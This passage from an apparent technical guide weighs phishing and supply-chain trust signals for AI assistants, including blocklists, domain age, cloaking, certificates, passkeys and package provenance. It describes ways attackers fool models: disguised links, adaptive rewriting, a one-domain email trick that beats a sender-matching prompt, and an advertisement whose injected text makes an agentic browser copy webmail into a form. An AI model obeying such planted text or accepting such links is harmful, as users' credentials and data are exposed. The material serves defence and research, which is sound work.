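These figures are seven years old, but *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) found that lists still differ in speed. The study covered 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. After the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, had listed a domain, four other lists took a median of 2.3 to 4.4 days to add it. A fifth took a median of 931 days, but that figure is probably an artefact. The data covered the Working Group's entries from 2021 onwards but the other lists only from May 2024, so an old domain could look years late. The shorter delays may be somewhat inflated for the same reason.

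An attacker can avoid a blocklist by moving to a new address, which in Lim and colleagues' data cost $1 under endings such as `.top` and `.shop`, and $6 under `.com`. If the attacker registers an invented name and uses it against only one company, the address may never appear on any list. An assistant should therefore reject an address that is on a blocklist and treat an address that isn't as unknown.

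### Domain age

Phishers tend to use new domains, so many security tools treat any domain registered in the last few weeks as suspicious. A script can look up the registration date through a public service called WHOIS or its successor, RDAP, but the records are often incomplete. Lim and colleagues got dates from these services for 62% of their domains. They raised this to 76% with other evidence, such as the day a name first appeared in DNS logs.

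Among domains that attackers had apparently registered themselves, the median age at detection was 16.3 days, so a rule that rejects domains younger than 30 days would have caught more than half of them. Age at detection depended heavily on which brand the attacker imitated. The median was 1.4 days for domains imitating the United States Postal Service but 440 days for those imitating Microsoft, so a 30-day rule would have missed more than half of the Microsoft imitations.

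The cheapest way to get past a domain-age check is to register a domain and wait. A domain costs the same whether the attacker uses it immediately or after two months, and an attacker who buys in bulk can always have some old ones ready. An attacker in a hurry can buy an old domain instead. The streaming group that Infoblox followed paid about $2,700 each for lapsed domains with a good history.

Attackers who break into an established website get an old domain without buying one. Cofense's *Immunity Evasion Defeating Security with Active Measures Long-Lived Domains* describes phishing on a domain more than ten years old. The biggest campaign in Oest and colleagues' data ran for 259 days on a domain the attackers had broken into, and the company recorded 145,306 visits by its customers.

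It is unclear how common break-ins are. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) estimates that attackers registered about three quarters of recent phishing domains, and it counts the rest as compromised. Lim and colleagues also classified domains as compromised by elimination. They looked for brand names, misspellings, random-looking names and bulk purchases, and assumed that any other domain belonged to an innocent owner. But the median "compromised" domain in their data was only 86 days old at detection, which is very young for an established website. Attackers probably bought many of these domains themselves and gave them unremarkable names.

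Age also causes false rejections, since every honest business has a new domain at some point.

### Popularity rankings

A popularity ranking orders domains by use, estimated from data such as visits from a sample of browsers, DNS requests or links from other sites. Security tools often treat the top million domains as safe. A typical phishing domain doesn't rank that high because few people visit it before the attack.

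The rankings were once very easy to manipulate. In *Tranco* (2019), Le Pochat and colleagues showed that a single web request could put a domain into the top million of Alexa, then the most widely used ranking. They built an alternative, also called Tranco, that combines several rankings over 30 days, so an attacker has to manipulate more than one ranking and do so for longer. Alexa's ranking closed in 2022, and researchers now commonly use Tranco, as Lim and colleagues did to filter hosting platforms out of their data.

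An attacker doesn't need to manipulate a ranking if a popular platform gives out free accounts. Strutt and Piscitello explain that phishers choose these platforms for their trusted names and valid certificates. Companies trust domains such as `pages.dev` and `windows.net`, so they also trust every customer's page there. Some platforms offer AI tools that can produce a close copy of a brand's page with a working login form.

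A phisher who opens a free account on a hosting platform gets the benefit of the platform's domain age and popularity. On some platforms, a checker can use the public suffix list to judge each customer's subdomain separately, but this doesn't work on Google Sites, where all customers share one domain.

### The wording of the address

A script can search an address for brand names, misspellings and words such as "secure" or "login". Oest and colleagues classified the addresses in their data this way:

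| Where the deceptive words appeared | Share of phishing addresses |
|---|---|
| In the registered domain | 27.9% |
| In a subdomain only | 8.6% |
| In the path only | 34.8% |
| Nowhere | 28.7% |

Checking the domain alone would have missed more than 70% of these addresses. Redirects also hide the wording, since only 4% of the phishing emails that the researchers could match to a page contained the address where the victim ended up.

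A language model can detect odd wording that no rule covers, but the same wording can also mislead it. Kong and colleagues tested this with their disguised addresses. In each test, they gave a model a short message recommending a link, such as a parcel service's "official tracking page", warned it about possible attacks, and asked it to judge the risk. The 12 models accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the malicious links, averaged over ten everyday situations.

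A phishing link gets part of its credibility from the message around it. In a small demonstration, Llama 3 8B accepted two plain attacks in 15% and 20% of runs and two disguised ones in 60% and 75%, with 20 runs for each attack. This gives a rough idea of how much the disguise adds.

The models accepted phrases that praised the site more often than imitations of a known address (71.5% versus 60.9%). They accepted short subdomains more often than long ones, but the length of the path made no difference. They also accepted newer endings such as `.link` and `.art` more often than `.com` or `.net`. Kong and colleagues suggest that attackers would do better with the older endings, which contradicts their own measurements.

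The benchmark also includes a simple adaptive attack. If a disguise did badly against a model, another model used the log to propose a reason and rewrite the disguise, for up to ten rounds. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, this raised the average acceptance rate from 14% to 33%. The rewriting took a few model calls and didn't require a new domain.

Most of the 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from September 2025, accepted about 85% of the links.

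Kong and colleagues then trained a small filter, URLGuard, on 280 labelled addresses. It lowered the acceptance rate of the model it was built from by an average of 81 percentage points. However, the benchmark contains only malicious addresses, so a filter that rejected everything would have scored even better, and the result doesn't show how many good links URLGuard would reject.

### Package metadata

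For packages, the closest thing to reputation is metadata, the description in the registry. In Raj and Sahu's classifier for suspicious packages, a standard measure of importance attributed 57.6% of the decisions to the number of maintainers and 24.5% to the presence of a GitHub link.

They then replaced the classifier, which combines 400 decision trees, with a single rule that treats a package as genuine if its metadata shows a maintainer or a GitHub link. On a score that combines missed fakes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98. The test sets had only 2 to 12 invented packages per model, so the two are best regarded as equal.

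Either fact alone satisfies the rule, and the person who uploads a package writes its description, so an attacker can defeat the rule by adding one line to that description. The link can even lead to the genuine project's code. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that attackers could fake the metadata and that they didn't test this.

The rule also penalizes honest newcomers. Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to flag new legitimate packages for months, because these may show no maintainer and no GitHub link. They suggest adding the date of the first upload and the pattern of later releases. Like domain age, these signals would take an attacker some time to establish, but the attacker can prepare them in advance.

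### Comparing a page's look with its domain

A copied login page has to look like the bank's, but it can't be on the bank's domain. Some detectors look for this mismatch. Phishpedia (2021) compared the logo on a page with a stored list of brands and their domains. PhishIntention (2022) also tested whether the page asked for a password. PhishLLM (2024) replaced the stored list with a language model, so it could recognise brands that nobody had listed.

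University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *PhishLLM*, a set of course slides from 2026, describes the newest of these detectors step by step:

1. The system finds the logo in a screenshot, then produces a caption for it and reads any text in it.
2. A language model receives this description and names the domain that the logo belongs to.
3. The system checks the answer by searching for that domain's logo and comparing the pictures. It also checks whether a search engine lists the site.
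4. A language model reads the page's text and decides whether the page asks for a password. If it doesn't, the system clicks on the buttons most likely to lead to a login form.
5. If the page shows one organisation's logo, asks for a password and is on a different domain, the system reports phishing.

This signal is harder to fake than the others so far, because the logo that deceives the victim also reveals that the page is fake. An attacker can remove or change the logo, but then fewer people will trust the page. That protection may be weaker for an AI assistant, which might enter a password on a page with no logo if the text and the form look right.

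According to the slides, PhishLLM gets good results, including on new attacks, but is weak against attackers who try to evade it, and its prompt injection tests are rudimentary and outdated. It also misses phishing pages that aren't login pages, and it can miss pages on compromised sites that search engines already list.

The detector can fail on genuine pages too. In the slides' example, the university's login page is under `uillinois.edu`, while its main website is under `illinois.edu`. A system that expects one domain for each logo may report the real login page as phishing. A designer can avoid this by getting the full list of domains from the organisation, but that requires maintaining a list again.

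### When the checker sees a different page

*Cloaking* means showing a harmless page to security tools and the malicious page to victims. The attacker's server chooses which page to send based on details such as the visitor's network address, country, browser type or a cookie from an earlier visit. If the visitor appears to be a scanner, the server sends an error message or the harmless page. Oest and colleagues call this normal for modern phishing sites. Ready-made phishing kits include these evasion features, so an attacker needs no special skill to use them.

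Cloaking undermines every check that reads a page's content, because the attacker chooses which page the detector sees. Suppose a perfect detector fetches Northbank's supposed login page and receives a soup recipe. It correctly reports that the recipe is harmless. The user then opens the same address and receives the fake login form. A better logo detector or a larger language model doesn't solve this, because the fake form never reaches it.

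In 2019, an experiment called PhishFarm measured how cloaking affects blocklists. According to a keynote at SecWeb, a workshop on web security, it found that cloaking gives phishers more time before detection and that filtering by country remained effective. Attackers still use cloaking. In Cofense's case, the attacker's server recognised the scanners that companies use to inspect links in email. Attackers can also put a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots, in front of the page.

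An assistant's best remedy is to check the page in the same browser session in which it will use it, instead of sending a separate scanner first. The attacker then has to show the malicious page to the checker or hide it from the assistant. This doesn't help if the assistant checks a link and then passes it to the user, because the user's browser makes a new request. The page can also change after the check, so the assistant should check again just before it enters a password.

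Another remedy is to use facts that the attacker's web server doesn't supply and can't change, such as a domain's registration date and owner. Lim and colleagues looked for cloaking in the name lookup by querying ten DNS services in different parts of the world. They found no sign that phishing domains changed their DNS records according to who asked. Some sites did adapt their language to the visitor, but they used code in the page to do it.

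*PhishLumos* (2025) takes this idea further. It starts from one suspicious address, looks for other sites with related infrastructure, and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the researchers' original data, and at least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them. The researchers treat the other fifth as phishing that all 90 engines missed, but some may have been harmless sites. The only test for false alarms compared the results with highly ranked websites, which wouldn't reveal mistakes about small ones.

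### Matching the sender with the link

A common form of phishing is an email from a stranger's Gmail account that links to another domain. A check can compare the sender's domain with the link's domain and flag the message if they differ. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested what happens when a developer tells a language model to rely on this signal.

The PhishNChips test imitates an assistant that handles email without supervision. The model reads a message and answers 1 to open the link or 0 to block it. Litvak combined 11 models with ten *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and ran each combination on 2,000 emails, for a total of 220,000 verdicts. Half of the emails were phishing, with real malicious links from two public feeds. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the emails' text. Litvak left out slow reasoning models because they cost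 too much for sorting mail.

Two numbers matter for each combination. *Recall* is the share of phishing emails that the model blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate emails that it blocks. General instructions gave a poor choice between them, as these averages over the 11 models show:

| Instruction | Phishing blocked | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Err on the side of caution | 93% | 57% |
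| Sort safe links from phishing efficiently | 70% | 30% |
| Avoid delays for a busy executive | 45% | 26% |

In many cases, the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when given the most cautious prompt and 97% when given the prompt about the busy executive.

Litvak then told the models to decide mainly by whether the sender's domain matched the link's. GPT-4o-mini's recall rose to 93.7%, from an average of 32.8% with six general prompts, and its false alarm rate was 3.8%. Litvak had developed the instruction on Google's Gemini models, and it worked on most of the other models without changes.

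Some cautious models did worse with the narrow instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5's recall fell to 75.4%, from an average of 94.6% with the general prompts, and Litvak concludes that a narrow instruction can replace a model's broader judgement. That may be true, but recall alone makes the general prompts look better than they were, because Haiku also blocked 81% of the legitimate mail with them.

#### One domain for both

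An attacker can satisfy the instruction by registering one domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the sender's address and the link. Of the 1,000 phishing emails, 73 had matching domains like this. They were polite business messages about contracts and proposals, with no urgent demands. Recall on these emails collapsed wherever the prompt relied on the match:

| Instruction | Ordinary phishing blocked | One-domain phishing blocked |
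|---|---|---|
| Match the sender with the link | 84.6% | 43.1% |
| Match them and distrust the email's text | 92.4% | 46.5% |
| Bare task with no advice | 54.9% | 81.2% |
| Err on the side of caution | 93.1% | 96.6% |

With the first two instructions, the models lost about half their recall. With no advice, they did much better on these emails than on ordinary phishing, so they were capable of suspecting such emails, and the instruction to trust a match made their performance worse.

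The models' explanations support this. Together, the 11 models let through 457 of the one-domain emails, and 281 of those answers were long enough to analyse. Litvak reports that 98% of the 281 cited matching domains as a reason, but the keyword search behind that figure also counted phrases such as "no red flags". Only about 65% mentioned consistent domains explicitly. The most telling answers came from models that noticed a problem and dismissed it. Grok 4.1 Fast called the path `/chase/poland/china.php` in one link "unusual" but decided that this "does not override domain consistency".

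The emails model the attack imperfectly. In Litvak's main example, the sender and the link are both at `flow.page`, a service where anyone can publish a page. A phisher with an account there normally couldn't send email from that domain, and a real mail system might catch the forged sender. The weakness is still real, because an attacker who owns a domain can also pass those sender checks.

#### Legitimate mail with links to other sites

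The low false alarm rate depended on the legitimate emails in the benchmark. In 98.4% of them, the sender and the link had the same domain. Real mail is different because colleagues share Google Docs and calendar invitations link to Zoom.

The models blocked legitimate emails with different domains 54% of the time, but the benchmark had only 16 of them, so Litvak wrote 100 more. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of the new emails and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%, compared with 3.8% and 1.1% of the legitimate emails in the main test.

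If one in five legitimate emails links to another domain, GPT-4o-mini's overall false alarm rate would be about 17% instead of 3.8%. The signal blocks honest people who use other companies' services, and it also accepts an attacker who spends $10.

The results also look better than they would in an ordinary inbox because the test used equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails. If one email in 100 were phishing, GPT-4o-mini would block about four legitimate emails for every phishing one, even at the original rates.

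#### Permission to override the match

Litvak tried to fix the instruction by telling the models they could block an email with matching domains if something else looked suspicious. The table shows six of the 11 models. The figures for one-domain phishing are uncertain by 10 to 12 points because there were only 73 such emails.

| Model | One-domain phishing blocked, original instruction | One-domain phishing blocked, with override | Legitimate mail blocked, with override |
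|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.8% | 57.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.1% | 76.7% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.2% | 84.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.9% | 98.6% | 36.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.8% | 98.6% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.5% | 91.8% | 38.8% |

The override helped a lot on some models and made others unusable for sorting mail. Qwen3 was unusual in resisting the attack even without the override. Litvak attributes this to the model weighing several signals at once. A simpler explanation is that it tended to block mail of any kind, since it also blocked 43% of the legitimate mail with the original instruction.

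Litvak reran ten one-domain emails on three models with the override. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each accepted nine, and Grok accepted seven. Litvak had picked the ten emails that all three models had already accepted, so these counts don't estimate how often the defence fails.

The explanations are more useful than the counts. Grok judged that `rededigitalchevrolet.com.br` fitted Chevrolet Brazil's official dealer network, without any record to check this against. The models could only judge whether a name sounded right, and an attacker can choose a name that does. Litvak concludes that better wording won't fix this and suggests giving the model outside facts, such as domain age, threat reports or a company's list of approved senders. An attacker can get past the first two by registering a new domain and waiting before using it. The list of approved senders is stronger because the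 attacker would have to take over an approved sender's account or domain.

### What it costs to fake each signal

A signal resists an attacker if faking it costs more than the attack earns or requires something only the genuine party has.

The first condition depends on the size of the attack. In Oest and colleagues' data, about one in 14 customers who visited a phishing page (7.4%) later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Suppose each victim is worth $200 to the attacker. A $10 domain then pays for itself with the first victim, after about 14 visitors. An old domain that sells for $2,700 pays for itself after 14 victims, or about 190 visitors. That price might stop a small fraud, but the biggest campaign in the study had well over 100,000 visits. If an assistant can approve a large payment, a single success may cover the cost of every signal an attacker can buy.

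Small increases in domain prices mostly push attackers to other cheap domains. Freenom gave away `.tk` domains until early 2023. Lim and colleagues counted 10,931 `.tk` domains that attackers registered in 2022 and only 52 in the first ten months of 2024. Over the same period, attackers' use of other cheap endings such as `.shop` grew. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025) reports more than 1.5 million phishing domains, a record and 38% more than the year before.

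The table ranks the signals by how hard they are to fake or avoid, starting with the weakest. The order of neighbouring rows is a matter of judgement.

| Signal | Cheapest way to fake or avoid it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring words in the subdomain or path | Write them | Nothing |
| A GitHub link in a package's metadata | Add one line | Nothing |
| Popularity or age of a shared platform | Open an account there | Usually nothing |
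| Harmless page content | Show scanners a different page | A ready-made phishing kit |
| No entry on a blocklist | Use a new domain | $1 to $6 |
| Sender and link on the same domain | Register one domain for both | About $10 a year |
| Age of a separately registered domain | Register it early and wait, or buy an old one | A fee and some weeks, or about $2,700 |
| Look of the page fits its domain | Drop the logo, or break into a suitable site | Fewer deceived visitors, or the work of a break-in |
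| Domain is on a list the organisation supplied | Take over a listed domain or change the list | A break-in, or a name the organisation let lapse |

Only the last signal in the table meets the second condition. An attacker can buy thousands of domains that resemble `northbank.example`, but can't register that one while the bank keeps renewing it. But the signal is only as reliable as the list, and the assistant also needs a way to confirm that it has reached the listed domain, which certificates and passkeys provide.

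## Choosing signals: certificates, passkeys and signatures

Anyone can host a page that returns a 200, but only one party at a time controls `northbank.example`. An *identity-bound check* therefore starts from a name or key that the designer already knows and succeeds only for whoever holds it. Browsers have run such checks for decades, mostly with certificates.

### How an authority tests control of a domain

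A certificate authority is an organisation whose signatures browsers accept. For the commonest kind of certificate, the authority tests only whether the applicant controls the domain name. Software does this automatically with a protocol called ACME, which Barnes (2019), in *RFC 8555*, describes in full. Suppose that Northbank wants a certificate for `northbank.example`:

1. The bank's software creates an account key pair. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and gives the authority the public key, which verifies them.
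2. The software asks for a certificate, and the authority replies with a token, a random string with at least 2<sup>128</sup> possible values.
3. The software joins the token to a fingerprint of its public key and puts the result in a file on the bank's web server. The file's path ends in the token.
4. The authority requests the file with an ordinary GET request and compares the contents with what it expects. If they match, it accepts that this account controls the domain.

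Step 4 resembles a liveness check, and the current rules require a successful status code, but the authority also expects content that nobody could have prepared before it chose the token. A server that returns 200 for every path fails. So does a server that copies the requested address into its reply, because the address contains the token but not the fingerprint. The fingerprint also stops an eavesdropper from using the bank's file to get a certificate for a different account.

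ACME has a second version of the test for applicants who would rather change the domain's DNS records than its website. The software computes a value from the token and the fingerprint and publishes it in a DNS record, which the authority looks up.

The certificate contains the domain name and the web server's public key. Each time a browser connects, the server has to prove that it holds the matching private key, and the browser compares the name in the certificate with the name in the address. An attacker who copies the bank's certificate therefore can't impersonate the bank without also having its private key.

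However, an attacker who owns `northbank-business.example` can legitimately complete the same four steps, because they control that domain. Barnes mentions that an authority might also check for known phishing domains, but blocklists are weak against new names. A valid certificate is therefore a weak signal by itself, but a valid certificate for `northbank.example` is a strong one, as long as the assistant already knew that this was the bank's domain.

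The proof can also be old. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, lets an authority reuse a domain test for up to 200 days, and the resulting certificate can last another 200. A certificate that is valid today may therefore rely on a test from 400 days ago, and a company that has let its domain lapse may still hold a working certificate for it. By March 2029, the two limits will fall to 10 and 47 days, for a total of 57.

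A few outsiders can pass the test without owning the domain. Barnes points out that a hosting company can always pass it for its customers' sites. Some websites redirect every unknown address to another domain, and because authorities may follow redirects, the other domain's operator can answer the challenge.

### Diverting the authority's request

The authority's request crosses the public internet, so an attacker who can divert it can answer it. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of IP addresses they can reach. Suppose the bank's server is in a block of 512 addresses, and an attacker who controls a network's router announces the half that contains the server. Routers follow the announcement for the smaller block, so the authority's request goes to the attacker, who returns the expected file and receives a genuine certificate for the bank's name.

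In *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues tried this in 2018 on a domain they had registered for the experiment, and obtained certificates from all five of the largest authorities. In a sample of 1.8 million certificates, they found that 72% of the domains were in blocks that an attacker could split in this way. An attacker can instead announce a block the same size as the victim's, which diverts traffic from only part of the internet. The average domain was vulnerable to that attack from 70% of networks.

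Criminals have used the method too. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites attacks on two cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and the Celer Bridge, in which attackers diverted traffic to obtain fraudulent certificates. The ballot requires authorities to repeat the domain test from several places on the internet. If the attacker has diverted only part of the traffic, some of those tests still reach the real server, which doesn't have the file.

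Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, had already adopted this defence, as Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues describe in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt*. Since 15 March 2026, every certificate authority has had to use at least three remote locations besides its main one. The locations that confirm the result must lie in at least two of the world's internet registry regions, under the rule Bonjean (2026) quotes in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*. The minimum number of remote locations rises to five by December 2026, according to SwissSign, a Swiss authority.

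Checking from more locations doesn't help much when the attacker announces a smaller block of addresses, because this diverts traffic worldwide, so every location reaches the attacker. The simple form of this attack is easy to notice because the real site goes offline almost everywhere, and networks can filter it using signed records of who may announce which block. Birge-Lee and colleagues demonstrated a stealthier version that keeps the site reachable. They proposed that certificate authorities delay issuing a certificate if the route to the server is new, which would force the attacker to keep diverting traffic for hours.

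An attacker can also divert the authority's DNS lookups instead of its web request. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?*, by Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, covers those attacks in its analysis of the defence. Since March 2026, authorities have had to verify the signatures on DNS answers if the domain's owner has set them up.

This remaining risk seems acceptable for most assistants. Diverting traffic requires control of a network's router, while registering a domain that resembles the bank's costs about $10. An attacker has little reason to divert traffic as long as a lookalike domain works.

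### Certificates with a company's name

Authorities also sell *extended-validation* certificates, for which they check the company's legal registration. Browsers used to display the company's name next to the address, often in green.

In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll founded a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and bought an extended validation certificate for it. The payment company Stripe, Inc is registered in Delaware. Carroll spent $177 and less than an hour on this. Apple's Safari browser then showed the company's name instead of the domain, so a visitor could not tell Carroll's site from the real one by looking at the address bar. The certificate authority had checked the registration correctly, but two companies in different states can have the same name.

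Google's researchers later removed the company name for some Chrome users and found that those users behaved no differently. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in 2019.

A script, unlike most people, could compare the company's registration number in the certificate with a stored one, which would have exposed Carroll's company. But a designer who can find and store the right number can just as easily store the right domain, and checking the domain also works for the many sites without an extended-validation certificate.

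The browser padlock meant that the connection was encrypted and the certificate was valid, which is also true of most phishing sites. Many people similarly misread it as a sign that a site was trustworthy. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants knew precisely what the icon meant. Chrome replaced it with a neutral settings icon in 2023 because of this misunderstanding.

### How a passkey works

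The browser checks that a certificate matches the address, but someone still has to notice whether the address is the right one. People often don't, and the models that Kong and colleagues tested accepted many disguised addresses. With a *passkey*, which replaces the password, software checks the address instead. A passkey is a key pair that a phone, computer or security key creates for one website, using the WebAuthn standard.

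Northbank's customer registers a passkey once:

1. The bank's server sends the browser a random challenge and the domain that the passkey is for, `northbank.example`.
2. The browser compares this domain with the address of the page. A page at `login.northbank.example` may ask for a `northbank.example` passkey, but a page at an unrelated domain may not.
3. The customer confirms with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The device creates the key pair and stores the private key together with the domain.
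4. The bank stores the public key in the customer's account.

Each login then works as follows:

1. The server sends a new random challenge.
2. The browser checks the domain against the page's address again and asks the device for a passkey stored under that domain.
3. The customer confirms, and the device signs a record that contains the challenge and the page's address. The browser fills in the address, so neither the page nor the customer can change it.
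4. The server verifies the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose the customer opens the fake login page at `northbank-business.example` and fully trusts it. If the page requests a passkey for its own domain, the device has none. If it requests the one for `northbank.example`, the browser refuses, because the page isn't on that domain. The attacker could start a login at the real bank and pass the bank's challenge to the customer, but the browser would refuse for the same reason. If the attacker persuaded the customer to create a new passkey on the fake site, its signature would contain the wrong address and come from a key the bank hasn't registered.

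In all these cases, the attacker gets nothing that the real bank would accept. This is also true when an AI assistant is using the browser. The model may mistake a well-written page for the bank's, but that error doesn't change the address in the signature. The protection depends on the browser and the device, so malware that controls either can defeat it.

A company with several domains can publish a list of the other domains that may use its passkey. The browser fetches this list from the passkey's own domain, so an outsider can't add a domain without taking over part of the company's site.

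SP 800-63-4, the 2025 digital identity guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, defines *phishing resistance* as the ability to prevent an impostor from getting the user's secrets or a valid login response "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. This applies however that person reached the fake site, whether through a bad link from an assistant or one in an email.

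Codes that people type in don't resist phishing, whether they come by text message or from an app, because a fake page can immediately forward the code to the real site and log in with it.

NIST recognises two ways to meet the definition. *Verifier name binding*, which WebAuthn uses, ties the response to the site's name. *Channel binding* ties the response to a specific encrypted connection, and NIST considers it more secure because it still works if an attacker has obtained a certificate for the real name. Passkeys use WebAuthn, so they are exposed to the routing attacks described above. If an attacker holds a fraudulent certificate for `northbank.example` and can divert the customer's traffic, the browser will accept the attacker's site as `northbank.example`.

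### Password managers

A password manager stores a password with the website's domain and offers to fill it in only when the domain matches. It offers nothing on `northbank-business.example`, so it protects the user for much the same reason a passkey does.

A password manager gives weaker protection than a passkey because the user can copy the password and paste it into a fake page. People learn to do this because managers sometimes don't offer the password on genuine pages, for example when an organisation's login page and main website are on different domains, as at the University of Illinois. Many managers also accept any subdomain of the saved domain by default, including one an attacker has taken over. The page also receives the password, which an attacker can reuse, whereas a passkey's signature is valid for only one login.

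An assistant's designer can prevent the model from pasting a password into the wrong page by having the password manager fill in the field directly, so that the model never sees the password. If the manager doesn't fill in the field, the assistant should treat that as a reason to stop. If the model can retrieve the password as text whenever that happens, the manager's check is no better than the model's judgement.

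### Hashes, signatures and provenance for packages

A registry's own hashes don't protect against a malicious publisher, but a *pinned* hash can help because it was recorded earlier. Someone reviews a version of the package and records its hash in the project's own files, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. Python's installer, pip, has an option that requires this for every package, and npm records hashes in `package-lock.json`.

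A hash match proves that the file is the same one the project recorded. It is useful evidence of safety only if someone reviewed that file carefully, and every update needs a new review. Many developers let a tool record the hashes and never read the code. The pinned hash then protects them from later changes, but not from a package that was malicious from the start.

A signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file. The npm registry signs every package it distributes, which lets an installer detect tampering on the way from npm, but npm signs malicious packages too. Until 2023, PyPI accepted signatures that authors made with their own keys. Many of those keys were impossible to find or verify, so users often couldn't tell who had signed a package.

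*Provenance* avoids long-lived personal keys. It is a signed record of where and how somebody built a package. The npm registry introduced it in 2023 and PyPI in 2024. It typically works like this:

1. The project's code is in a public repository, and a build service such as GitHub Actions turns it into a package.
2. During the build, the service issues a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the build script.
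3. Sigstore, a public signing service, checks the token and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
4. The build signs a statement with the package's hash and its source repository, and publishes the statement with the package.

Provenance ties a package to a GitHub repository much more strongly than a link in the package's description, which any uploader can add. To get provenance from the genuine project's repository, an attacker would have to run code in that project's build.

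An attacker can create a repository, build malware in it and publish the result with valid provenance. The mere presence of provenance is therefore as weak a signal as the presence of a site certificate. The checker has to compare the repository named in the provenance with one already known to belong to the project.

| Check | What a pass proves | Malicious package that still passes |
|---|---|---|
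| Hash matches the registry's list | The download is what the registry holds | Any malware on the registry |
| Hash matches a pinned one | The file is the one that the project recorded | Malware that was there when somebody recorded the hash |
| The registry's signature is valid | The file came from the registry unchanged | Any malware on the registry |
| Provenance exists | A known build service built the file from some repository | Malware from the attacker's own repository |
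| Provenance comes from the expected repository | The project's own build produced the file | Malware that somebody put into the project or its build |

Provenance is optional on both registries, so a checker can usually learn very little from its absence. But if a package's earlier releases all had provenance and the newest doesn't, the assistant should wait until somebody has found out why.

### When the first name is wrong

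All these checks compare something with a name or key recorded earlier, so they preserve any mistake made then. If a customer creates a Northbank account on the fake site, the passkey will work there at every visit, and the password manager will fill in the password there but not on the real site. Similarly, if a package was already malicious when its hash was pinned, the malicious package will pass the check.

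This *first-enrolment problem* is serious for an assistant because models produce made-up names. If a model produces the wrong domain for the user's bank and the assistant saves it, every later check will enforce that wrong domain. The first name has to come from a source that the attacker doesn't control, such as the back of the user's bank card, a paper statement or a list from the user's employer. Search results are a worse source because attackers can get their pages into them. For packages, the name can come from the project's documentation, although even genuine documentation can be wrong, as the unclaimed names on 120 domains show.

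Enrolment also matters for accounts that already exist. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, argues that NIST's new rules leave a gap by letting somebody who has logged in with a weak method add a strong one to the account. An attacker with a stolen password could therefore register their own passkey. The attacker's later logins would pass the site's strongest check, and the passkey would keep working after the owner changed the password.

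Attackers usually get around a passkey by exploiting the site's weaker login method. Most sites that accept passkeys also accept a password with a texted code, for customers who have lost their device. A fake page only has to display a message that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password and code, which makes the account as easy to phish as one without a passkey. An assistant's designer can't remove this option from the site, but can prevent the assistant from using it. If the passkey fails, the assistant should hand over to the user and explain that the site may be fake.

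### When the publisher or the build is the problem

An identity-bound check accepts whoever controls the name, the key or the build, including a thief. In September 2025, the maintainer of several very popular npm packages received an email from `npmjs.help`, a domain an attacker had registered, asking them to update their account's two-factor authentication. The maintainer entered a password and a one-time code on the fake site. The attacker used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, including `chalk` and `debug`, from the right account and under the right names. If the account had accepted only a passkey, the fake site would have received nothing useful. Projects with pinned hashes kept the old versions unless they updated during the few hours before the malicious ones were removed.

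Provenance can also be correct for a malicious package. In December 2024, an attacker tampered with the build of Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition, and added a cryptocurrency miner. Two of the malicious versions had valid provenance from the project's repository, because the project's real build had produced them. The attacker later used an old access token to publish two more. Those had no provenance, which a checker could have noticed.

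Harmful releases don't always involve stolen credentials. In March 2022, the maintainer of `node-ipc`, an npm package that many other projects used, added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The publisher, account and source code were authentic, so no identity check would have rejected the release. Only someone who read or tested the new code, or a rule that delayed new releases until others had done so, could have caught it.

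### Agents that carry data between sites

Logging in to the right site isn't enough if the assistant then takes data from that site to another one. Browsers use the *same-origin policy*, which dates from 1995 according to the University of Washington, to prevent web pages from doing this. A page's *origin* is its protocol, full hostname and port (a number that identifies a service on the server). A script on one origin generally can't read a page from another, even if one page is embedded in the other. An advertisement inside a webmail page, for example, can't read the emails around it.

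An *agentic browser* contains an AI agent that can read pages and often click and type. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven of these browsers in January and February 2026. They worried that an advertisement in a webmail page could contain text telling the agent to include the whole page in its summary and to type the summary into a form in the advertisement. When the user asked for a summary, the agent would read the emails, follow the text and fill in the form, which would then submit itself. The browser wouldn't intervene, because the agent has permission to read both the webmail page and the advertisement, and to type.

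The browsers differed a great deal in what their agents did. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested ChatGPT Atlas twice, since its Agent Mode adds abilities:

| Browser | Reads embedded pages from other origins | Reads a password hidden by dots | Types text when the user asks |
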